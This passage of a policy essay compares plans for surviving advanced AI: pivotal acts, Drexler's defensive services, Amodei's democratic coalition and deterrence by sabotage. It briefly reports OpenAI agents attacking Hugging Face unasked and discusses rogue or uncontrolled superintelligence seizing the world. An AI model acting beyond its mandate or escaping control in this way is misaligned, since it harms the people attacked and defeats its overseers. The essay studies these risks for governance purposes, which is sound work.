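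He is right that the system needs surveillance and some way of dealing with states that stay out. Another commenter, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, suspected that a non-nuclear pulse device would still need a chemical warhead, so a network of emitters would amount to a network of missiles. If the system was in the United States and located a rogue AI in China or Russia, would it fire? Yet another argued that an overly sensitive detector would shut down nearly everything and an insensitive one would miss the rogue AI. An accurate one would need constant updates, which an attacker could corrupt. A foreign government would have similar worries about false alarms and who writes the updates, even if it had no rogue AI and no wish to build one.

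The two routes still differ, despite Yudkowsky's questions. If states install the emitters on their own territory and control them, they have agreed to most of what the system can do to them, and only the holdouts face force from outside. MIRI's treaty later took much the same form. Yudkowsky came to see such a treaty as the only real political success. He told the New York Times that anything less would be a "sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If anyone builds it, everyone dies," researchers warn*. His question about countries that refuse also applies to the treaty he now favors.

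Critch's other critics thought the problem was persuasion. One wrote that nearly everyone who talks about pivotal acts imagines a world like the present one, where they worry about extinction and most organizations do not. The commenter argued that saying the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help people who have no way to make the UN care, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter agreed with Critch about the downsides of advocating unilateral action, but said its advocates were not committing a fallacy, just much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions.

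This point may decide between the two routes, and events since 2022 have strengthened Critch's case a little. For example, people took MIRI's warnings more seriously than expected. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published an essay proposing a deal between all major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would scale up slowly, without racing each other in secret, and would be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is close to a pivotal process and fills in some details Critch left out, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to it.

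The commenter Rob B raised a drawback of Critch's approach that its supporters tend to pass over. He argued that if people treat pivotal acts as villainous, those who think one is necessary will stop discussing it in public and may rush into it unprepared. He also thought that every extra step and participant would slow down the most careful projects while careless ones caught up. He proposed a bargain. He would publicly encourage people to take pivotal processes seriously, while giving them a 2–5% chance of being what saves the future if anything does, and Critch's side would do the same for pivotal acts. Another participant had already put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%.

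Open discussion among researchers may well produce better plans, but foreign governments and competitors can read it too, and they might mistake a scenario that researchers are only analyzing for one they intend to carry out. Critch's worry about jokes applies even more to serious papers by people at leading laboratories.

A reader of Critch's first post questioned the assumption, shared by Critch and Yudkowsky, that the first safe AI cannot protect people while other projects keep running. The reader suggested that a leading project could help deploy vaccines against new viruses, help rivals reach compromises, and threaten to shut down any AI that actively tried to harm large numbers of people. The reader thought this threat would break fewer norms than shutting down all other projects in advance, and asked why an attacker's advantage must be so large that none of these measures would work.

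## The case for defensive AI services as the less provocative plan

In section 32 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that attackers would have no large advantage in a world that prepared early enough. He was thinking mainly of runaway AI, not rival governments. He thought people could live alongside superintelligent AIs with their own aims, even ones that did not share human values, if they first used AI of similar ability to build strong defenses. Many researchers assumed instead that such an AI could seize the world by physical force.

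Drexler relied on the difference between having an extraordinary ability and being the only one to have it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "superpower" for an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. An AI that could break into any computer would have a superpower today, but not if other AIs had already rewritten the world's software and proved mathematically that it was secure. He noted that some practical operating systems already come with such proofs.

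### From design contests to permanent security

His plan starts with the simulated contests between attackers and defenders. He wanted these contests to cover nearly every technology that is possible on paper, and the defenders could have as many machines as they liked.

Once builders had installed the winning defenses, surveillance and physical security measures would continue indefinitely. They would guard against anything an untrustworthy actor could physically do, whatever its stated intentions, and their planners would lean toward caution.

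Drexler compared this with the familiar proposal to build an extremely powerful AI that takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. He thought nobody could define those values in a way that people would generally accept, or build a system they would trust with the job. He also thought it would be difficult to take control, openly or by stealth, without provoking "effective, preemptive opposition from powerful actors". He wrote that defensive services could make the world physically secure while avoiding these problems.

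A pivotal act is less ambitious than running the world, but rivals would have reason to oppose it too. A government that expects a foreign laboratory to melt its chips has a strong reason to stop the laboratory first.

### Who would let the builders prepare?

Drexler did not really show that defensive services would escape the opposition a pivotal act would face. The discussion under his heading "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities" is about resources. He expected that people could mobilize enormous resources for something as important as their own survival, and he wrote of what "civilizations as a whole" would pursue. This leaves out the possibility that one part of civilization would try to stop another. The dispute is about whether the United States and China would let each other prepare. Assuming they would does not favor defensive services over a pivotal act,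 which would also go smoothly if nobody opposed it.

Ongoing surveillance and security measures make opposition more likely because they act on other states. To know the most a foreign army could do, the services need information about its factories, laboratories and stockpiles. They presumably need it whether or not the foreign government agrees, since Drexler wants the world to be secure regardless of what hostile actors prefer. He expects well-designed measures to be mild, and says their designers could make them as acceptable as possible, provided they still work globally. So if a government rejected every measure that worked, the services would have to override it or leave a gap in global security.

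Even the design contests might alarm rivals. To test defenses, an AI system would invent thousands of attacks, and a foreign intelligence service that learned of the project could reasonably wonder where those designs were going.

Drexler admitted that his brief analysis raised more questions than it could answer, including how the perceived interests of powerful, cautious actors might align well enough for a transition. Drexler, who describes himself in *About the Author* as a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, has since tried to answer some of them in *AI Prospects*, a series of essays he began in June 2024. Much of the series concerns what would make a rival government want the same outcome.

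### Half of a much larger total

States sometimes fight because each wants more than the other will give it. In a London talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argued that advanced AI could leave states with little to gain from this kind of greed. The title refers to Pareto improvements, which are changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. He made the argument again in a 2024 essay with the same title.

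Suppose two states each hold half of the world's resources, and AI is about to multiply the total from 1 to 1,000. A state could settle for half of the new total (500) or try to take 90 percent (900). Drexler assumes that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same amount. The natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.2 and that of 900 is about 6.8, so the larger share contains 80 percent more resources but is worth only slightly more.

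Drexler acknowledges in a note to the 2024 essay that the gap of 0.6 between the two shares would be the same even if the total had not grown, because 90 percent is 1.8 times as much as 50 percent. He replies that people don't think this way, since most would be much keener to double an income of $100,000 than to have $200 million instead of $100 million.

The argument works better if it accounts for the chance that a grab fails. Each state now holds 0.5, so its gain from any outcome is the log of its new holding minus the log of 0.5. The table assumes that a state that tries for 90 percent and fails keeps what it has today.

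| Growth in the total | Gain from taking half | Gain from taking 90 percent | Grabbing pays if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | 100% |
| 50 percent | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

With no growth, the state has nothing to lose by attempting a grab. With thousandfold growth, an equal split already provides 92 percent of the gain, and a failed grab would lose all of it. A war that left the state poorer than it is today would make the gamble even worse. Large growth also gives the other side less reason to fight over an unequal split. A state left with a tenth of the total would have less than a third of what it has now if the total grew by 50 percent, but 200 times what it has now if the total grew a thousandfold.

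This reasoning applies to a state that wants resources in order to enjoy them. But a state with 900 can also build nine times as many weapons as a state with 100, and the poorer state may worry about that however rich it has become. Drexler conceded in 2024 that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective from around the end of 2025, he accepted that abundance gives states a motive to cooperate but does not make them secure. He thinks defenses can protect a poor state from a very rich one, so the case for sharing depends on whether the defenses work.

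### How sure of winning a state would have to be

Drexler's other reason for restraint is that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (May 2025), he pointed out that experts disagree even about what current AI can do, and that new algorithms keep reducing the computing power developers need. Governments also don't know what their rivals know. In 2023, American investigators discovered that a Chinese hacking operation, Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. Secrecy within each government makes this worse, because policy analysts cannot see everything their own side has learned.

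He assigned payoffs to this choice two weeks later in *Coercive Cooperation*. Each of two powers either cooperates, by aiming for defenses that keep both safe, or seeks domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, he wrote "±100?" for each, because nobody knows who would win. The gap between 95 and 100 is small because of the argument about abundance.

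With these numbers, a state would prefer an open contest to mutual cooperation only if it were more than 97.5 percent sure of winning, which few leaders could honestly claim. At 97.5 percent, the contest is worth 97.5 − 2.5 = 95, the same as mutual cooperation.

But the result depends heavily on the value of winning. Drexler noted that so small a gap reflects only material welfare, and may give too little weight to the pleasure of defeating an enemy or winning back lost territory. If those pleasures raised the value of winning to 200, a state that was 65 percent sure of winning would prefer the contest. Leaders have often been that sure of wars they went on to lose. Uncertainty can also encourage racing, because a government that cannot tell what its rival is building cannot tell whether the rival is keeping its side of a deal.

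Drexler worries that if the uncertainty disappeared, a state that believed it was losing, rightly or wrongly, might turn to nuclear weapons. He suggests that it could explode one at high altitude off the enemy's coast, which would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centers, for hundreds of kilometers inland without directly killing anyone. It would be gambling that the enemy would retaliate in kind and not against its cities. He therefore considers a clear lead dangerous for the leader too, which is an argument against seeking the kind of advantage a pivotal act requires.

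### Testing the payoff table

The table as printed does not support Drexler's claim that states with mutual confidence and good information would choose to cooperate. Even a state certain that the other will cooperate gets 100 from seeking domination and only 95 from cooperating. If the other state seeks domination, cooperating yields −100, and fighting back cannot be worse and will probably be better. Seeking domination is therefore the better reply to either choice, even though both states would prefer 95 each to the resulting contest.

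One way to deter cheating is to detect it in time. Drexler says that no state willingly accepts subordination, so a state that saw the other seeking domination would presumably abandon cooperation and compete. Suppose cooperation is worth 95 to each side, domination is worth 100, and the contest that follows detection is worth 0 on average. A 6 percent chance of timely detection is then enough to make cheating worse than cooperating. If domination is worth 200, the chance must be above 52.5 percent.

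The other way out is for the defenses to work so well that attacking a defended state gains little. Cooperation can hold only if that gain falls below 95. The next table uses invented numbers for two cases, with Drexler's own numbers in the third column. In both cases, attacking a defended state yields 60, because the attacker has spent a fortune on weapons that mostly fail and has lost a trading partner.

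| This state | Other state | Drexler's numbers | Weak defenses | Strong defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Seeks domination | Cooperates | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperates | Seeks domination | −100 | −20 | 80 |
| Seeks domination | Seeks domination | ±100, taken as 0 | 0 | 0 |

With strong defenses, each state does better by cooperating whatever the other does, with payoffs of 95 against 60 or 80 against 0, so the two would not need to trust each other. With weak defenses, a state under attack still suffers, and each state does best by matching the other's choice. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if a state thinks the other is at least about 36 percent likely to cooperate. Two governments in the middle of an arms race might not trust each other even that much.

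Both cases assume that the two states have equally good defenses. If only one has working defenses, it can still gain 100 by dominating the other, and it no longer needs to fear a counterattack. The undefended state could see this even if its neighbor had no intention of dominating it, so a unilateral buildup is much more alarming than a joint one. Drexler did not specify in his 2019 analysis who would own the services, but in later essays he calls for coordinated deployment that each side can verify.

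The numbers would also change over time. The original table applies until the defenses work, so a state that wanted to dominate its neighbor would do better to act before the defenses were finished.

### Winning by scale

The gain from attacking falls below 95 only if defense can beat offense. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (December 2024), Drexler wrote that the idea of "defense-dominant technologies", which inherently favor the defender, misleads people because it assumes that attackers and defenders deploy forces of roughly the same size. He expects AI to make huge differences in scale possible, so defenders could win with ordinary technology by building far more of it. If stopping one drone took ten interceptors, defenders could build a hundred for every drone.

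Outproducing the attacker is a plausible way to beat a terrorist group or a runaway AI with few factories. It is harder to do against a rival great power, whose factories would also be growing. If both sides expanded production a thousandfold, the ratio of defenses to attacking drones would not change. Defense can outnumber offense only if the defender is far richer than its rival or the rival builds less than it could.

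A far richer defender could also build a far larger attacking force, so its rivals would have more to fear from it. Restraint by a rival requires an agreement and some way of checking it. Drexler does pair the mass deployment of defenses with verification, and he says that together they could neutralize existing offensive weapons and prevent new ones. Those weapons presumably include nuclear missiles, which several governments regard as their guarantee of survival. These governments would probably want to know that the new defenses worked before they let anyone neutralize their missiles.

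This plan comes with little engineering detail to judge it by. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler offers what he calls a truism, that advanced AI resources "properly positioned, can thwart anything". He gives the example that even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it had started, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. He admits that intervention on this scale immediately suggests dystopian prospects. The example also depends heavily on AI being "properly positioned", since monitoring gene synthesis everywhere means monitoring it inside Russia and China. A commenter on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, complained that an essay in the series was mostly "vague big metaphors" and explained nothing mechanistically. That seems too harsh for the arguments about incentives but fairer for the defenses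 themselves.

Other supporters of defensive plans are more hesitant. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an early 2026 essay that lists the AI model Claude as co-author, Ammann proposed that coalitions of people and AIs invest in defenses such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and hardening software. Her best guess was that the world favors defense, but she called this an empirical question that is hard to answer with confidence. If it favors offense, she wrote, "there may not be much anyone can do". She thought people should act as if defense could win, to preserve the chance of building the technology and institutions that would let it win. Advocates of a pivotal act would answer that if defense cannot win, years spent on defenses would use up the time in which somebody could have acted.

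### Switching late

Drexler considers it unrealistic to expect governments to give up the arms race now. In the December 2024 essay he described a "pivot", a switch to cooperation late in the race but before a crisis. Analysts would first study defensive systems and discuss them unofficially with their counterparts in rival countries. As AI advanced, growing uncertainty would make the old policies look reckless, and official negotiators would take up the existing plans. States would then change their forces together and check each other's progress. In the final stage, the great powers would remain independent and still have disputes, but these would no longer threaten anyone's existence.

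The idea goes back to his 2018 talk, in which he predicted that reality would eventually give business as usual "a hard shove". People would then reach for whatever plans were available, so he wanted good ones to be ready. He hoped for policies that could seem acceptable to both the US military and the Chinese Communist Party. By 2025 he was emphasizing that officials need not endorse these plans in advance, as long as some analysts had done the work.

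He says that such preparation "need not trigger opposition", because governments already make contingency plans for transformative AI. This is easier to believe than the corresponding 2019 claim, but it covers much less. The 2019 claim included building the defenses and switching them on, while the later essays cover only studies, draft proposals and informal talks. A rival has no obvious reason to attack these and might even want to join them. Announcing this preparation would probably provoke very little, but under his plan governments would take the provocative steps later, when they are most afraid of each other.

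Drexler's forecast of the order in which capabilities arrive makes this worse. He expects secure software first, then ways for states to show each other selected facts without revealing everything, then enormous manufacturing capacity, then the ability to design and deploy new systems quickly. Overwhelming defenses come last because they depend on all the others. Rivals would therefore be able to mass-produce new weapons before any state could protect itself, and Drexler accepts that a phase of offense-oriented competition may come first. He sees an advantage in this, because the factories, contractors and military laboratories that grew during the race could turn to building defenses and so would have less reason to resist the change.

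The defensive plan may also be too slow. Drexler thinks states might take years to change their forces, or perhaps only months. If the dangerous period lasts between three months and two years, as Yudkowsky guessed, states might finish in time only if negotiators had agreed on almost everything beforehand. Ammann concedes that her plan may not help much if AI takes off very fast and soon. Someone who expects slow progress by many competing developers has much more reason to prefer defensive services to a pivotal act, regardless of how rivals react.

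### Pressing a rival to cooperate

One power might be ready to switch before the other. For that case, Drexler proposes "coercive cooperation", which means pressuring an adversary to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides. Ordinary coercion tries to extract concessions, but this pressure is meant to help the other government overcome its own obstacles. That government may not know that working defenses are possible, its military may be organized around winning wars, and it may fear that any step toward cooperation will be exploited.

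Some of the pressure comes from the arms race, which becomes faster and more frightening for both sides, and some comes from ordinary diplomacy. Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy. "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning, because the speaker would obviously do it anyway. A promise to answer an attack on an ally with a nuclear strike is a threat, because carrying it out could be disastrous for the speaker and an enemy might not believe it. In an AI arms race, a government could warn its rival that continued competition risks destroying both countries. Drexler considers this more credible and less provocative than promising punishment, though he notes that states will also have threats available, "despite their potentially toxic side-effects".

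A rival would find the demand easier to accept than a pivotal act because it would keep its chips, its government and its own defenses. Drexler wants open technical analysis to show that the proposal would leave the rival safer. A government about to destroy a rival's computers could not offer comparable reassurance. Drexler also suggests looking for allies among the rival's own analysts and avoiding a public confrontation.

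The proposal is harder to defend if the other side refuses it. Drexler argues that if a government understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it, this signals potentially hostile intent, and the first government's arms buildup would then be a natural response, not a punishment. But he also lists ignorance and mistrust among the main obstacles to cooperation, so a refusal will often mean only that the other government doubts the defenses or the people offering them. An outsider would find it hard to tell these doubts from hostility, and a government that confused the two would start building weapons against a country that was merely unconvinced.

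The buildup also weakens the distinction between warnings and threats, because a government chooses whether to build more missiles, while nobody chooses whether a storm arrives. Officials in the other capital would hear that an arms buildup will follow unless they accept a new security system designed abroad, and they may not care that the plan classifies this as a warning. Drexler's retrospective describes military competition as a source of leverage for this kind of diplomacy, which would give them another reason for suspicion. An early, secretive or one-sided campaign of coercive cooperation could set off the buildup it was meant to end.

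He does say that the other side should be welcome to apply the same pressure. If Beijing applied it first, it would propose that the United States limit its offensive weapons and open some military sites to inspection, and warn that China would keep arming until Washington agreed. American officials would probably ask to see the Chinese defenses working, and to have their own in place, before they gave anything up.

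## The case for a lead held by a coalition of democracies

Drexler wanted the great powers to turn to cooperation while neither could be sure of winning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would rather have democracies get clearly ahead first and then offer to cooperate. His plan falls between a pivotal act and a buildup of defensive services, because the coalition would not destroy anyone's chips but would need a lead so large that competing with it looks hopeless.

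### Supply chain, stick and carrot

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would first secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The worst adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off taking the same bargain as everyone else. They would give up competing, receive all the benefits, and avoid fighting a superior enemy.

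Amodei's current guess was that a coalition of democracies should hold the lead in AI. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favor democracy by itself, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted democracies to set the terms on which it arrived. If all went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the lead.

Others had similar ideas around the same time. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) had already used Eisenhower's speech as a model for how the United States and its allies could lead in AI. Zelikow (2024) urged Washington to secure a "democratic advantage" with its allies and wanted the agenda to serve the whole coalition's defense.

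Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more urgent case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He thought the US government would have to take charge of the work, protect it from Chinese spies and build a coalition of democracies around it. He wanted a comfortable lead partly for safety, because a country only two months ahead would not have time to stop and fix a dangerous system.

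In Aschenbrenner's final bargain, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its internal affairs. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. He wanted the United States to make this offer partly because China might otherwise try to sabotage the American project if it saw itself losing.

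In both versions, the rival loses access to chips and watches the coalition arm before it receives an offer. Amodei would start sharing benefits with friendly countries earlier, but the rival would still have to respond to the loss of chips and the military buildup without knowing whether an offer would ever come.

### How Amodei's position changed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still thought a substantial slowdown was out of the question. He wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to enforce an agreement to stop. But he thought democracies could slow the autocracies by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years. This would give democracies time to build AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. He called the ban on selling chips to China perhaps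 the most important single action available, because China was several years behind in mass-producing the best chips.

By June Amodei had worked out more details of the coalition. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that members share chips freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other with AI, including cyberdefenses, drones and shared intelligence. This part resembles Drexler's defensive services, except that the defenses would belong to one side. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join. If it didn't, he thought the coalition would be well placed to contain and outcompete the regimes that stayed out.

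In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown after all in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps, the last of which was for democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

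Amodei still wanted to preserve the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he had said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

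A rough calculation shows how tight this constraint is. In the better of two scenarios for 2028 in an Anthropic paper, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. If China kept up its pace while developers in the democracies worked at half speed for two years, those developers would gain a year of extra time and lose a year of their lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so democracies that slowed down alone to gain that time would use up roughly the whole lead, even in the scenario Anthropic hopes for.

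The plan therefore needs China to slow down too, either because it lacks chips or because it agrees to. Amodei pursues both, but a chip shortage may make agreement harder to reach. China might still want a mutual slowdown if it feared that the United States was about to gain a permanent lead, but it would be less keen on one that kept it in second place.

Some Americans object that Amodei is giving away too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Donald Trump, who answered the call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". An overseas reader could reasonably conclude that Amodei's position is the moderate American one.

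### Would winning the race be worth anything?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, answered the 2024 essay within weeks. His *The AGI Entente Delusion* argued that the strategy was against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He thought developers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If so, whichever side won the race would lose control of its own AI. He wanted the United States and China each to ban uncontrollable AGI at home, out of self-interest, and to compete over AI tools that people can control.

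This is a strong argument if control is that far off. Amodei's reply is that control is a matter of time and effort, and that a lead provides the time. In September 2026 he moved some way toward Tegmark's position, writing that AI systems should build better AI systems "very carefully, if at all". They still disagree about whether trying to stay ahead gives developers time or makes them rush. Experience is mixed, since Amodei has found reasons for caution while his company is near the front, yet he says that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make the risks worse.

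In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from around the turn of 2025, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the usual assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and that governments know this. A rival government that shares them has strong reason to treat the leader's project as a threat to its existence, and may go to war over it. A technology powerful enough to defeat a great power would also be very hard to control. Anyone who did control it could overrule courts and voters at home, which would undermine the purpose of a race to protect democracy. If the assumptions are false, the dangers are smaller, but there is also less reason to race.

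They concluded that the two powers face a problem of trust. Each would prefer mutual restraint to a race if it could be confident that the other was also holding back. This is like the high-risk version of yefreitor's game, where neither developer has a reason to race unless it thinks the other probably will.

Amodei argues in his essays that China must not get ahead in AI, but Chinese planners could use his reasons to argue that America must not get ahead. He wrote in June that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In January he doubted that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with powerful AI, which might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or blind the satellites that detect launches.

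By Amodei's own comparison, a lead of one or two years could also frighten a rival badly without being large enough to make resistance pointless.

His best reply is that a dangerous race may still be the better option if a Chinese victory would be a disaster and no one can enforce a halt. Katzke and Futerman's case would then depend on whether the two countries could verify an agreement. Amodei now thinks this is worth attempting, though he warns it will be difficult.

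### Is the other side running?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, doubts that China is in the race Americans describe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, traced the idea of a race to 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies then used the idea to argue against regulation and for military contracts, some because they believed it and others for the money. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors saw evidence that the idea misrepresents China's priorities, and thought it was undermining cooperation.

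Spending offers some support. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state spending. If China's government were convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, it would probably try harder to close that gap.

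The evidence on the other side is more about Chinese companies than the Chinese government. Chinese models are by some measures as capable as American ones, and often cheaper, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively copying the abilities of leading American models. Anthropic had earlier accused three of them of holding more than 16 million conversations with its AI, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This suggests that Chinese companies want to stay close behind, as Mueller thought Chinese leaders might be content to do. A rival that follows closely is less alarming than one racing for dominance, but it makes a lead much harder to keep.

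ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questioned the urgency. It noted that Amodei's earlier writing put the crucial moment around 2026 while Anthropic's later paper put it at 2028, and complained that AGI is always two years away. It also doubted that new capabilities would change the military balance almost immediately, because armies take time to absorb technology. If so, a lead in models would matter less than either side fears. However, AI has improved quickly since 2024, so the slipping date is weaker evidence against urgency than it looks.

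Haydn Belfield, another Cambridge researcher, found two cases in which Americans raced against rivals who were doing much less than the Americans feared. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. The German army had given up on a rapid bomb program by 1942, but the Americans continued theirs after learning this. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had counted four such Soviet missiles, while the United States had about forty. Fear of the gap had meanwhile encouraged an American buildup, which the Soviets then tried to match.

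The cases show that sincere, well-informed people can be badly wrong about a rival. They are less useful for judging whether people are wrong now, because Belfield chose cases where the fear turned out to be mistaken. The Soviet Union, by contrast, did have a secret bomb project in the 1940s. Outsiders can also test Chinese AI models, whereas Szilard could not examine the German project. Outsiders know roughly how capable the models are but much less about what the Chinese government wants to do with them.

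A false belief that countries are racing to build advanced AI can start such a race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by teaching officials to see AI as a matter of national survival. The essay drew on Nathan Sears, a political scientist who thought that humanity failed to remove several threats to its existence in the twentieth century because governments put national security first. Aschenbrenner's defenders could answer that China would have noticed the military value of AI anyway.

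### What Beijing has said and done

China has responded to the chip controls most clearly by imposing controls of its own. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its restrictions, the commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. China's market regulator began investigating the American chipmaker Nvidia the following week. In October 2025, after Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and both governments suspended their latest measures for a year.

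China retaliated and then bargained, much as in an ordinary trade dispute. It has also spent heavily on making its own chips. Amodei says it would do so regardless, so selling it American chips would only help it in the meantime. But the controls may have made the effort larger or more urgent, and nobody can observe what China would have spent without them.

China's verbal reactions have been consistent. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against working on AI with "authoritarian regimes". A Chinese spokesman replied that China opposed drawing lines by ideology and stretching the idea of national security, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*. That July, another spokesman said that China would not compete with any country for influence, in response to a report by US senators that was not specifically about AI. Governments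 often say such things whether or not they are true.

Amodei's September essay drew a sharper response. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The Korea Times reported that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. A senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back other countries' innovation, but he did so in an essay published the same day as Amodei's, so it was probably not a reply.

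Less than two weeks later, Beijing agreed to regular talks on AI with Washington despite the angry words. But it was negotiating with Trump, and Amodei speaks for a company. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser who wrote to The Straits Times, worried about the longer term. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he thought it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. He suggested starting from what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did when they limited nuclear missiles.

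These reactions respond to the opening step of the plan, while the United States has only a modest lead. None is a first strike or evidence of a secret program. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. That has not happened yet, so the answer has to be inferred.

Chinese leaders would probably look closely at what the final bargain would require of them. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades studying how to avoid the same fate. In his essays, Amodei also hopes for uncensored AI that could help dissidents and that dictators could not block, and he wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Under his June 2026 plan, China could join the coalition only by giving up AI-powered repression. That may be a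 good condition, but China's rulers could see it as a threat to their hold on power. So the bargain might make the Chinese people richer and safer but leave the leaders who would have to sign it worse off.

Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference deals with this problem, while leaving the dissidents somewhat worse off. But China would have to stop competing before it received most of the benefits, and would then have little to bargain with if a later American president changed the terms.

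## The view that any bid for dominance invites sabotage

Amodei's plan depends on China waiting for an offer while a coalition pulls ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, thought no great power would wait. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they predicted that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give one country sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could destroy them in return.

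Readers have often conflated the forecast that states will sabotage bids for dominance, whatever anyone recommends, with the advice that governments should make the threat of sabotage clearer and steadier because the alternatives are worse. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they could not tell which claim the proposal rested on, and a commenter who defended the proposal under their article agreed that it could have been clearer. The forecast bears more directly on announced plans because, if it is right, other states will normally respond with sabotage to a pivotal act they can see coming.

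### Why success and failure both threaten other states

Hendrycks restated the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), written with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety. They argued that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent and field new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. An American promise to use such an AI peacefully would not reassure Russia.

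A failed project could be just as threatening as a successful one. On this view, developers would reach superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. People would supervise very little of this work, so the developers could lose control of the result. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, including allies of the one that built it.

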